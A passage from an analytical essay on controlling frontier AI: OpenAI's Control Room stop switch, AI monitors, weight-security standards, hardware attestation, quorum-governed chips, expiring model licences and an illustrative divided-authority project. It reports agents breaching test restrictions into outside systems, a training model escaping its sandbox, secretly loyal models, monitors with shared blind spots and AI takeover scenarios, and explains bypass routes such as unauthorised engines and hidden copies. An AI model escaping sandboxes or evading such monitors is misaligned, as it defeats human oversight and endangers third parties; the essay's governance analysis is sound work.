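3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If it may, the engine runs the model and returns the output.
5. If a person or a monitoring system has told Control Room to stop the job, the engine refuses the request.

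After a stop, the researcher's code keeps running but receives no more output from any model on any engine. This halts reinforcement learning, which needs a steady supply of new attempts for scoring.

OpenAI put the stop command in a few central inference systems rather than in the researchers' code. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the company did this because all research requests go through those systems, whereas many teams write the researchers' code and change it often. A bug in one experiment therefore can't disable the switch.

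The 35-second delay comes from a cache. Control Room could not handle the volume of requests if every engine waited for a new answer each time, so engines apparently reuse recent permissions. Each permission is in effect a licence that lasts about half a minute. OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay.

If Control Room breaks down or someone disables it, the engines reject every request until it is working again. OpenAI can tolerate this strong "never" measure more easily than a hospital could, because a few lost hours of research harm nobody outside the company. Control Room does not cover ChatGPT or OpenAI's other public services, which have their own systems for taking models offline.

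The obvious way to bypass Control Room is to start an engine that does not request its authorization. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that OpenAI continually searches its infrastructure for such engines. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents bypassed the restrictions on a test and entered another company's systems. This is evidence that a system under someone's direction can reach the infrastructure meant to contain it. The technology site CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent assessment showing that it has closed every way to bypass Control Room, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job.

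### One employer on both sides

Control Room can veto research jobs, which separates the power to stop a job from the power to run it. A researcher's own code might otherwise have combined the two.

Control Room does not divide authority over OpenAI's models, because its operators and the researchers work for the same company. A chief executive who wanted a dangerous experiment to go ahead could tell the researchers to start it and the operators to let it through. Of the three things a holder needs in order to refuse, the operators have a technical means and their own information, which comes from the monitoring systems, but they lack a separate superior.

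The arrangement should still protect well against a careless researcher, a faulty program or an agent released by accident, because management would want to stop all of them. Two launch-bunker officers under one colonel provide the same kind of protection.

### The time and computing power it takes to decide

Control Room's 35 seconds begin when it receives the order to stop, but in an earlier incident the delay was in giving the order. In September 2026 a model in training bypassed the internet restrictions on its test environment and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within about a quarter of an hour, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, staff expected the run to stop automatically, and when it did not, they were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped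 it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

A faster switch would have saved very little of that time if people had still been confused about whether to use it. The more useful change is that a monitoring system can now send the order to Control Room automatically when it rates a problem as serious enough. A false alarm may interrupt an expensive experiment, however, and OpenAI has not said how many false alarms there are.

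OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) explains how the monitoring works. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every *token*, or fragment of text, that it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more capable automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring finds something worrying. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false positive, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. A case that used both periods in full would take an hour to reach Control Room, which would add at most 35 seconds.

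OpenAI estimated that monitoring requires roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it covers, although the figure varies a good deal between jobs. A company that used 10,000 chips for monitored work would need about 2,000 more to monitor it. This large expense falls on the organisation whose work the monitoring may interrupt. A laboratory in a hurry will be tempted to monitor less, much as the Treasury was tempted to put off buying mules.

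The monitors are also AI models, since people could not read that much output. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. But a monitor that resembles the model it watches may have the same blind spots, so one trick could fool both. Using a monitor from another developer would reduce this risk but would show a competitor what the model is doing.

### Two approvals for a copy of the weights

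An engine that avoids Control Room still needs a model to run, so whoever controls copies of the weights has another chance to stop it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for guarding the weights. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the top level in a scheme that the research organisation RAND published in 2024. Security at this level could plausibly defeat an operation comparable to a thousand experts working for years with up to $1 billion and the backing of a state. The standard is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, which consulted security staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. The task force hopes to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029.

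The draft keeps the weights in *weight enclaves*, isolated groups of machines inside a network with no outside connection. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only tested and signed code. Research experiments conducted by AI models run elsewhere on the network, so that a program a model has just written never runs in an enclave.

Critical operations involving the protected models require *dual authorisation*. The draft adapts a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which defines the term as approval by two authorised people. This is a two-person rule rather than a dual key, because both people can work for the same company. The draft also requires two people to be present in the most secure areas. Employees with the most sensitive access are subject to special protocols for custodians and to restrictions that continue after they leave.

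Suppose an engineer asks to copy the weights to an enclave in another city, and a custodian must give the second approval. If the custodian relies only on the engineer's description of the transfer, the engineer can deceive him by lying. He needs an independent way to check which file is leaving and which machine will receive it. Participants in a root key ceremony make a similar check when they compare cryptographic fingerprints.

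Even a careful custodian answers to the laboratory. Under the draft, the laboratory's chief security officer or a site security manager also decides whether a facility meets the requirements. This makes sense for a standard about theft, which the owners of the weights want to prevent, but it offers little protection if the owners themselves want to misuse the model. A laboratory could change that without altering the machines by giving one of the two approvals to someone it cannot dismiss.

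Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service. If governments have to do some of the vetting, they will gain some say over who can be a custodian, and so take on part of the laboratory's administration. The draft also treats a misaligned or compromised model as an insider threat. It has no measures specific to that threat yet, but many of its defences against spies would also make it harder for a model to copy itself out of the laboratory.

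### Running a model without being able to read it

Control Room and dual authorisation rely largely on software, and whoever controls the machines may be able to replace that software. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, made this point in a speech about future AI infrastructure. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports that he said current safety work assumes the hardware is secure and someone can pull the plug, and that he wanted kill switches built into the hardware.

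Hardware can also protect a developer from its supplier. A developer that rents chips from a cloud company needs the company to run its model but doesn't want it to read the weights, copy them or use the model for itself. Encryption in storage does not achieve this alone, because a chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. The chip therefore has to keep the decrypted weights away from the people who own and maintain it. In outline, such a system works like this:

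1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. The developer sends encrypted weights to the data centre and keeps the decryption key.
3. The chip loads a program and sends the developer a signed statement with the program's fingerprint and a random number that the developer has just chosen. This step is called *attestation*.
4. The developer checks the signature, the fingerprint and the number. If all three are right, it sends the decryption key in a form that only this chip can read.
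5. The chip decrypts the weights internally and encrypts each answer before it leaves.

The random number stops the cloud company from replaying an old statement from a chip it has since tampered with. To prevent the company from redirecting the model, the program must also accept only requests signed by the developer or its customers, and must refuse any request it has already answered. Otherwise the company could record a legitimate request and submit it again, which would be serious if the request was to make a payment.

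The cloud company keeps its power over logistics. It can allocate chips, repair them and switch them off, and it can see how much electricity the model uses and how much data goes in and out. Its role is like that of the fuel service in the imaginary missile regiment.

All this depends on the developer trusting several people it may never meet. A manufacturer could certify a fake chip or keep copies of the secret keys. The program could have a flaw that leaks the weights, and its fingerprint would still match, because a fingerprint only shows which program is running, not whether it is secure. An attacker with physical access to the chip might also measure its signals or open it.

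Current chips fall well short of the SL5 draft's requirements. Thiergart and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which depend on a protected area of the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code. Under the draft, the AI chip would do both itself, so that it stays secure even if the rest of the server is compromised. Commercial designs are also not meant to resist physical attacks. The cloud company's staff have the easiest physical access to the chips, so for now the developer has to trust them not to abuse it.

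A chip can also leak data through a series of operations that are each harmless on their own. For example, a program allowed both to save its working memory to a shared area and to send that area's contents to a technician could leak the model's weights. The draft describes two possible remedies. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that checks the sequence of tasks as well as each task. The other is for a developer to restrict the chip to a few bundled operations that it has verified to be safe in any combination. This avoids waiting for the manufacturer but may be more complicated to set up.

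A more basic difficulty in using the compute administrator to restrain the developer is that a cloud company cannot tell whether a customer is running a hospital's email or a hacking campaign if it cannot read the weights or the requests. Microsoft was already in this position with Unit 8200 because of its privacy commitments, and better encryption would make such blindness permanent.

One option is to run the monitor inside the protected chip. The developer and the cloud company would both inspect the monitor's code beforehand, and attestation would show both that this version was running. The monitor could read everything but would send out only an alarm. The cloud company would then have its own information without seeing its customer's secrets. It would still have to trust the monitor's accuracy, and somebody would have to pay for the extra computing.

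### Rules that change only with a quorum

If a manufacturer can use an ordinary update to change the rules its chips enforce, it ultimately controls those rules, and so does any government that can coerce it. In 2025, James Petrie and colleagues proposed *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEG, to avoid this problem.

A flexHEG device adds a second processor that monitors how the AI chip is used and blocks anything that breaks the rules. These rules might limit how many chips can work together, or how much computation can go into training one model. The chip and the second processor sit in a sealed enclosure designed to resist tampering. The designers wanted people who distrust each other to be able to inspect the second processor's design and agree that it does what its makers claim.

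A set number of outside parties must consent to any change in the rules, under the same *k*-of-*n* principle as the internet's root key. Suppose seven governments each hold a signing key and any five can approve a change. Each government examines the new rules and, if satisfied, signs a cryptographic fingerprint of them. The device installs the rules if it counts at least five valid signatures. It also has to reject rules older than its current ones, because a superseded set still has five valid signatures and the device's owner might prefer it.

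If the governments can't agree, the old rules stay in force. This makes the rules harder to weaken, but also harder to fix quickly if they have a flaw. A designer could let three governments tighten a limit and require five to relax it. This would work better for numerical limits than for rules written as code, because a device can easily check that a new limit on computation is lower than the old one, but would have much more trouble deciding whether one long program is stricter than another. Three governments could also lower the limit to zero, which would give them a veto over every device.

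The list of governments is itself a rule. If five of the seven can change it, they can expel the other two, and if nobody can change it, a government that loses its key or collapses will keep its place for as long as the device lasts. Requiring six signatures to change the list might be a reasonable compromise, though two lost keys could then make the list permanent.

FlexHEG was a design proposal in 2025, and the state of ordinary chips in 2026 suggests that large-scale use is years away. It needs tamper protection and control over code that does not depend on the rest of the server, and Thiergart and colleagues find that commercial chips lack these. They warn that such features take years to develop and that customers have to approach manufacturers while a chip is still being designed. A sealed box around existing chips could come sooner than a redesigned chip, but technicians would have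 to cool and repair equipment they were not allowed to open.

The argument for starting early is that nobody can add the hardware in a crisis. However, powerful states could use a quorum to control everyone else's computers, and a secret flaw in the device would give that control to whoever found it. Both arguments seem sound to me, but the second matters less if the rules cover only the largest training projects, which few organisations can afford.

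### A key that has to be renewed

*Model locking* applies the same idea to one model rather than to every chip. The weights stay encrypted, and a chip can decrypt them only after a third party releases a key. The developer still decides what the model does and a cloud company runs it, but neither can start it without the third party.

If the third party releases the key permanently, it loses its veto, just as the warhead agency does when it hands over an unlocked warhead. It can keep the veto by issuing a licence that expires. The chip then needs a clock that its owner cannot turn back, and it must erase the key when the licence expires.

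The length of the licence determines both how quickly the third party can stop the model and how long the model can keep running if the third party's systems fail. If a licence lasts for a time *T* and the chip renews it at every interval *R*, a decision to refuse renewal stops the model between *T* − *R* and *T* later, depending on when the last renewal was. An accidental failure to renew has the same effect, because the chip cannot distinguish a refusal from a broken connection.

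| Licence lasts | Chip renews every | Longest wait for a refusal to take effect | Shortest outage that could stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| 1 day | 6 hours | 1 day | 18 hours |
| 7 days | 1 day | 7 days | 6 days |
| 90 days | 30 days | 90 days | 60 days |

The third party could also send an immediate cancellation, but the cloud company controls the network and could block the message. An expiry needs no message, so the company cannot block it. A sensible system would probably use both, with cancellation for ordinary emergencies and expiry in case the supplier refuses to cooperate.

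A licence that lasts half a minute is workable inside OpenAI because the engines and Control Room are part of the same infrastructure. A hospital that depended on a foreign agency's key would want a licence that lasts at least several days. But an agent that is breaking into computers can do a lot of damage in that time, so the third party might offer long licences for answering emails and short ones for cyber operations. This would work only if the chip can restrict each licence to its intended use.

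Another weakness of model locking is that the developer may have an unlocked copy. Unless training took place entirely inside protected chips, the weights existed somewhere in readable form. The dealer in Shamir's scheme poses the same problem. A third party that wants a real veto therefore has to get involved before training begins and check that every later copy is locked too.

Companies already license ordinary programs using similar software for issuing and renewing keys. The chip is again the uncertain part. Until AI chips can resist an owner willing to take them apart, a lock of this kind should delay a determined cloud company or government but might not stop it.

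### Limits that need no key

Physical limits avoid some of these problems, because there is no key to steal or official to bribe. The SL5 draft places one at the edge of each weight enclave to cap how fast data can leave. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, stored in one byte each. At ten gigabits a second, a thief who had taken over every computer in the enclave could send out a full copy in about 13 minutes. At one megabit a second, he would need about three months. The slower link could still carry about 20,000 words a second, plenty for many research uses.

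A thief could shorten the three months by compressing the weights, and the model's answers could help a competitor train an imitation. The limit also hinders honest users. Thiergart and colleagues require large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted physical media, and they accept that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They speculate that sites might exchange their results by courier once a day.

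*Inference-only chips* would limit what an administrator can do with a model rather than how fast the model can be copied out. Training needs chips that can change the weights repeatedly and exchange large amounts of data with one another. A chip with the weights fixed in its circuits could run a model but not alter it, and a chip with only slow outside connections would be poorly suited to training a large one. An administrator with only these chips could serve customers but could not easily build a more powerful successor.

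Companies already sell chips specialised for inference, mainly because they are cheaper to run. These chips may still be able to train models, though at greater expense, and a government with no alternative might accept that expense. For a useful guarantee against training, the manufacturer would have to show how much slower it would be on thousands of these chips working together, even with software optimised for the task.

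Nobody can relax a physical limit in an emergency, or tighten it after the chips have left the factory. Inference alone is enough for most of the misuse people fear in the short term, since a hacking agent, for example, only needs to run. Reinforcement learning has also blurred the line between running a model and training one, because the attempts a model learns from are themselves inference. This is why Control Room can halt a training job by refusing it output. An inference-only data centre could produce those attempts in bulk and send them to a smaller site with ordinary chips, where the developer would update the weights.

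## A divided-authority design for a frontier AI project, worked through

Locks on chips and model weights restrain the head of an AI project only if somebody else controls the keys. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the think tank Forethought, argues that such restraint will matter a great deal because a few people, or even one, could use very advanced AI to seize power over a country, including an established democracy.

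### How a few people could seize power

Coups have always needed helpers, and even a dictator falls if enough soldiers, officials and workers refuse to obey him. If AI systems did those people's jobs and obeyed one leader, he would no longer have to persuade anyone. The danger is greatest in the armed forces, where a head of state could insist during a crisis that new military robots put his orders first.

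A chief executive whose engineers were mostly AI systems could also tell them to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would help design its successor and pass the loyalty on, until an army bought robots that ran on a later model. The robots might pass every test and still take part in a coup. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their goals until they can act on them.

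Exclusive access to advanced AI is dangerous even without disloyal robots. A small group with sole use of the best systems for hacking, weapons design and political strategy might need very few troops to seize power, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody intervened.

All of this assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in those fields, which no system did when the report appeared in April 2025. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people will control humanity's future at about 23 per cent, assuming that AI far more capable than people arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes involving company leaders alone add up to only about 8 per cent, because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. Most of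 the risk involves a head of government, for example one who joins forces with a leading AI company. The numbers rest largely on the author's gut feeling, but the reasoning suggests that a government should not be the only check on an AI project.

Davidson and colleagues recommend spreading decisions among more people. AI companies would have strong independent boards, and contracts would let both the company and the government veto especially dangerous projects. They also want companies to share access to powerful systems. For example, auditors and employees could use the models that do AI research, so that nobody could build in a secret loyalty that others couldn't detect. They would prefer to avoid a single national project, but if a country sets one up anyway, they suggest that its legislature approve top appointments and removals.

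The report concedes that a powerful leader could abolish many of these safeguards on the way to a coup. But it argues that he could not remove all of them alone, and that he might never consider a coup if he saw no clear opportunity.

### A cluster owned by several governments

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes that several governments jointly own the computers used to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. He bases the project on Intelsat, an international organisation that ran communications satellites.

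The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would buy shares and agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project. A board of governors would direct the project, with votes in proportion to shares, and would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to develop the models. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model.

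The United States would own 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would be for countries that kept to the rules, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Any four founders could therefore block a major decision. If the eight smaller founders held equal shares, four of them would own only 7.5 per cent of the project.

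The key rule does not quite match the voting rule. The weights are split so that the United States cannot decrypt a model alone, but six smaller founders could in principle decrypt one that the United States had voted not to release. Requiring an American share every time would prevent this, but it would also give the United States a permanent veto over use of the model.

MacAskill includes the kill switches in case the United States seizes the data centres after the project has built AGI. Half of the sites would be on American soil, though, so American officials might be able to disable the switches there first. He describes his proposal as tentative and expects many of the details to be wrong. He says its drawbacks include more bureaucracy, a risk of falling behind competitors and greater difficulty maintaining security.

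Governments already pool computers on a smaller scale through EuroHPC, a joint undertaking of European states that combines publicly owned supercomputers. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how a 2024 amendment let EuroHPC set up "AI Factories" that offer this capacity to European users for training models. An ordinary research cluster doesn't need nine kill switches, but EuroHPC shows that states can share ownership of expensive machines.

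### An illustrative design

MacAskill mainly divides power between governments. The design below also divides it by function. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has proposed it in this form.

The *Board* directs the project. Member governments appoint it, and it chooses the models' tasks and training goals.

The *Operator*, a company with a ten-year contract, administers the computers. Its fees come from an account that the Board cannot freeze. The Operator should come from a country other than the one with the most votes on the Board, because its nationality, as well as the machines' location, can affect which law applies to them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson et al., 2025), a review of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, warns that a foreign operator can bring a local data centre under foreign law.

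The *Custodian* is a group of nine people, each with a share of the key to the weights. Six of them must agree to release the weights to the cluster, under licences that expire after seven days. The legislatures of nine member countries each appoint one keyholder for a single term, and only a court can remove a keyholder. The Custodian also has its own auditors. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a similar separation, with one team to manage risks and another to measure them.

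None of the three bodies can appoint, pay or dismiss the others. Any one of them can stop work, but starting it takes two.

| Act | Who proposes | Who must consent | Time allowed | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | Board | Custodian | 30 days | The run does not start |
| New use of a model | Board | Custodian, unless it has already approved that class of use | 5 days | The new use does not start, and existing uses continue |
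| Emergency stop | Any body | Nobody | One minute to take effect | The work stays stopped until two bodies agree to restart it |
| Change of rules | Any body | All three bodies and two-thirds of the members' legislatures | 180 days | The old rules remain |

Suppose the Board wants to train a model to design medicines, using 50,000 chips for three months. It sends its goals, data and code to the Custodian, whose auditors look for hidden instructions. Six keyholders then sign a cryptographic fingerprint of the plan, and the Operator checks that the job it received matches the fingerprint. In the sixth week, the Operator's staff notice the job sending data to a machine not in the plan, and they stop the job. The Board explains that an engineer mistyped an address. The Custodian's auditors confirm this, and the two bodies restart the run after two days.

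The restart rule is necessary because the Operator might have disagreed. If one body could stop work indefinitely, every project would in effect need the consent of all three. The design lets any two bodies overrule the third, which then cannot stop the same work again without new evidence.

Power is divided less equally in practice than on paper. Whatever the others decide, the Operator can leave the machines off and the Custodian can let a licence expire, while the Board can only give orders. Overriding a refusal would mean replacing the Operator or going to court to remove the keyholders, which could take months. The design therefore favours "never" (the model doesn't run without authorisation) over "always" (it runs whenever authorised). That seems right for a large training run but not for a hospital that relies on the model, so the hospital should keep an older, less powerful model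 in reserve under a much longer licence.

### Capture and private use

Imagine that a president gains control of the Board. He can propose anything, but he needs the Custodian's consent to train a new model. He could bribe or threaten six keyholders, or hide his purpose by asking for a cyber-defence model and building a secret loyalty into it. The auditors have a fair chance of noticing a crude attempt. Davidson and colleagues suggest giving separate human teams control of different stages of development, so that no one team could insert the loyalty unnoticed. They also suggest taking a fingerprint of the finished weights and regularly checking the weights against it, to reveal later tampering.

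If the president also controlled the Operator, he would control two of the three bodies and could restart work that the Custodian had stopped. The licence limits this to seven days. After that, he would have to get the weights out of the chips by force, and current chips do not reliably resist someone with unlimited physical access. The design should therefore stop a president who controls only the Board, but it may only delay one who also controls the data centres. nonplus worries about an alliance between a head of government and an AI company, which is close to this second case.

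The Operator might instead misuse the model for its own benefit, since it already has the machines, electricity and skilled staff. It could start secret copies while a licence was valid. The Custodian's auditors could look for them by comparing the cluster's electricity use and chip-hours with the approved jobs. But if the cluster had 100,000 chips and the comparison was accurate to 1 per cent, the Operator could hide its use of 1,000 chips. At eight chips per copy, that would be enough to run 125 copies continuously. The chips would therefore have to block unapproved requests, because the comparison is too crude to detect a small theft.

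### Bargaining with the off switch

A body that can stop work can also demand something in return for letting it continue. The Operator might threaten a shutdown to get a higher fee, or the government of a country with a large data centre might cut off the electricity to win another seat on the Board.

Users can also lose access because of a dispute that does not involve them. In June 2026, the American government made Anthropic switch off its newest models over concerns about domestic cybersecurity. Leicht (2026) writes in *The Moonshot*, a commentary on the shutdown, that officials did not seriously consider the effect on allies, and he concludes that no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI.

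Spreading the machines across several countries reduces the power any one host has over the project. If half of the cluster is in one country, a quarrel with that country can halve the computing power. With four equal sites in four countries, the loss would be a quarter. The sites can also work together while keeping control of their own machines. The OECD describes a French and British collaboration in which each national computing centre would contribute to shared training but retain control of its equipment and data.

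The drawback is that training across several sites is slower. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites an experiment in which a small model took roughly twice as long to train across separate sites. He adds that a scattered cluster is harder to secure and monitor. A reasonable compromise would be to train on one or two sites and run the finished models on all four, so that no single host could cut off the users. The host of a training site would still have a strong bargaining position.

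### An attack when the keyholders are out of reach

Suppose a foreign cyberattack is shutting down hospitals in three member countries, and the Board wants to use the newest model against it. The attack has also damaged telephone networks. If each of the nine keyholders has an 80 per cent chance of being reachable, at least six will be reachable about 91 per cent of the time. If the chance is only 60 per cent, at least six will be reachable less than half the time.

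The Custodian can prepare for this by approving some defensive uses in advance, such as finding and repairing flaws in the members' own computers. The cluster would always have valid licences for these uses. Breaking into the attackers' computers would still need six signatures, so the members would have to accept that the project might be unable to strike back for days.

Advance approval for emergencies gives people a reason to fake one. In the American system of 1956, a base commander could obtain bombs by certifying that there was an air-defence alert. The Custodian can avoid that weakness by approving in advance only actions it would let the Board take even without an emergency. A president who invented a cyberattack could then use the approval only for actions of that kind, such as repairing hospital computers.

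### Convenience and competition

The list of approved uses would probably grow, because each addition would save five days and most would be harmless. If the Custodian moved a fifth of the remaining unlisted work onto the list every year, about two-thirds of the originally unlisted work would be on it after five years. The keyholders would still have their titles and keys, much as the Atomic Energy Commission kept legal custody of bombs it could no longer withhold.

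To slow this down, each approval could expire after a year unless the Custodian deliberately renewed it. The auditors could also occasionally submit an improper request to see whether anyone refused it.

Competition can weaken a joint project too. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* recounts that Intelsat's definitive agreements took effect in 1973. Intelsat then faced competition from national and regional satellite systems and fibre-optic cables, and it became a private company in 2001. MacAskill would prevent such competition by having members agree not to train rival models. That would stop competitors with looser rules from undermining the project's rules, but it would also leave members without an alternative if somebody captured the project.

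### When AI agents work for all three bodies

The custodians of the 1950s had weaknesses, but they were separate people. In an AI project, the Board may use AI agents to write its proposals, the Operator to schedule jobs and watch for intruders, and the Custodian to audit code. If all these agents run on the same model, one fault could affect all of these bodies at once.

Suppose a reviewer misses 5 per cent of dangerous proposals. If the Custodian's and the Operator's reviewers make independent mistakes, both will miss the same proposal 0.25 per cent of the time. If they are copies of one model and have the same blind spots, both will miss it 5 per cent of the time, so the second review adds nothing. A secret loyalty would be worse, because the model could review thousands of ordinary proposals honestly and then approve a dangerous one that served whoever it was loyal to.

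The Board has a particular advantage here because it sets the training goals. If the Custodian also used the project's own model, it would be relying on a model trained to the Board's goals.

Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, describes a future in which nobody would need to plan any of this. In a passage quoted in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026), she writes that agents could come to run an AI company's operations and develop its next models. If governments and armies depended on those models, she thinks the agents could then seize power themselves. Steckler doubts that rogue AI would overthrow governments by military force. He is more concerned about poorly controlled AI in the armed forces, and thinks many of the remedies for that would also help against a takeover. Separate models for separate bodies would be useful on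 either view, because an ordinary software fault in a shared model could affect every body that uses it as easily as a plot could.

Giving the Custodian a model from another developer would help, but less than it might seem, because developers train on similar data and their models may make similar mistakes. Suppose 1 per cent of dangerous proposals get past every current model, and each reviewer independently misses 4 per cent of the rest. Two different models would then both miss about 1.2 per cent of dangerous proposals, compared with about 5 per cent for one model alone. If their errors were fully independent, both would miss only about 0.25 per cent.

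Even this remedy would be hard to get if the joint project had a monopoly on training the best models, because the Custodian would have to audit them with something weaker or with the project's own products. Davidson and colleagues oppose a single national project for the same reason, since the AI systems doing its audits might themselves be disloyal. The joint project could license a second team to train auditing models on part of the cluster, under goals that the Custodian sets. That would use a good deal of compute and give the second team dangerous skills of its own.

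When humans hold the keys, AI has no part in the final step. Six people with key cards can refuse to sign anything they do not understand, and an AI agent cannot sign for them. But they can read only a few plans a month, and they will probably depend on AI summaries of the rest. A capable model might also be very persuasive. Human keyholders are therefore best for rare decisions, such as a large training run, where a month's delay is tolerable and they can question the engineers in person.

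Ordinary software suits the simplest jobs. A short program can count signatures, check a fingerprint and stop the chips when a licence expires, and it cannot be persuaded to make an exception. Davidson and colleagues want autonomous weapons to have this kind of off switch, which does not depend on a neural network behaving as its designers hoped. But such a program cannot judge whether a proposal is wise, and an AI agent might find a flaw in the program. People should be able to read all of its code, and no AI agent should be able to change it.

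None of these remedies is enough alone, but they have different weaknesses. The Custodian could use separate models to search millions of lines of code, people to make the few large decisions, and simple software to enforce those decisions. The stop command should need only the software and one person, because it has to work when the models are the problem.

### The case against dividing it

Slower response is the most obvious drawback of dividing authority. In this design nobody has to wait for permission to stop, and most everyday uses already have approval, so the delay mainly affects new models and new kinds of use. Some of the 30 days would overlap with planning that a large training run needs anyway. A fast-moving project would still lose time whenever the auditors found something they did not understand.

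The objection that the design blurs responsibility is harder to answer. If a secretly loyal model got through, the Board could say that the auditors had approved it, the auditors could say that the Board had deceived them, and the Operator could say that it had only checked a fingerprint. Army officers and Treasury officials defended themselves similarly after the Crimean winter. Naming one proposer for each act and publishing the reasons for every consent would help investigators afterwards, but there would still be no one person with a duty to make the whole project work.

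Belfield would solve this by having the United States make the decisions in a joint project, with American security agencies guarding the cluster. Allies would share the cost, receive information and give advice, and they could withdraw if they disliked the result. He thinks formal voting would risk gridlock. The threat to withdraw is a real check, especially from countries that make essential parts of the chips, but it is slow and would have little force once the United States had a finished model and no longer needed its allies' help.

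An older proposal, Time's *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, goes further and would make one international facility the only place in the world where high-risk AI research is legal. This would end the race between laboratories, but it would also leave no second laboratory to notice if something went wrong in the first.

The strongest objection to this design may be that the project would lose ground to less restrained rivals. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the company's pause in September 2026 came "at a real competitive cost" and that the company often makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. If a divided project started with a six-month lead and lost two months a year to its procedures, a rival that otherwise kept pace would catch up in three years.

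How much delay a project can tolerate depends on which countries belong to it. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) estimates that in October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. China had the equivalent of 231,000, and the other six G7 countries had 79,000 between them. A coalition that included the United States could lose some time and still have far more compute than China. A coalition without the United States might fall too far behind to catch up if it followed the same procedures. Compute is only one part of the competition, however, and a rival could also steal the weights.

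Rivals might accept similar limits if each could check that the others were keeping to them. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, calls for faster work on the technology to verify this. It also says that policies should not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories and countries. Until such technology works, the members of a divided project risk being overtaken if their lead is too small to absorb the delays their caution causes.

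Giving more people access also increases the risk of espionage. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, the British physicist who spied on the Manhattan Project for the Soviet Union, as a reason to worry about including allies, but replies that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with some of them. The illustrative design limits this risk because a keyholder never sees the weights and cannot use one share alone. The auditors are a greater risk because they have to read code and data that a foreign intelligence service would pay a great deal for.

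A country can avoid some of these drawbacks by not centralising AI development. Several companies with similar models could watch one another, and capturing one would not be enough. Each company could still divide control of its own model by contract, directing the model itself while a cloud provider ran the computers and an outside trustee held a key. If all three were American, they could restrain one another but would answer to the same government, so at least one would need to be outside that government's authority.
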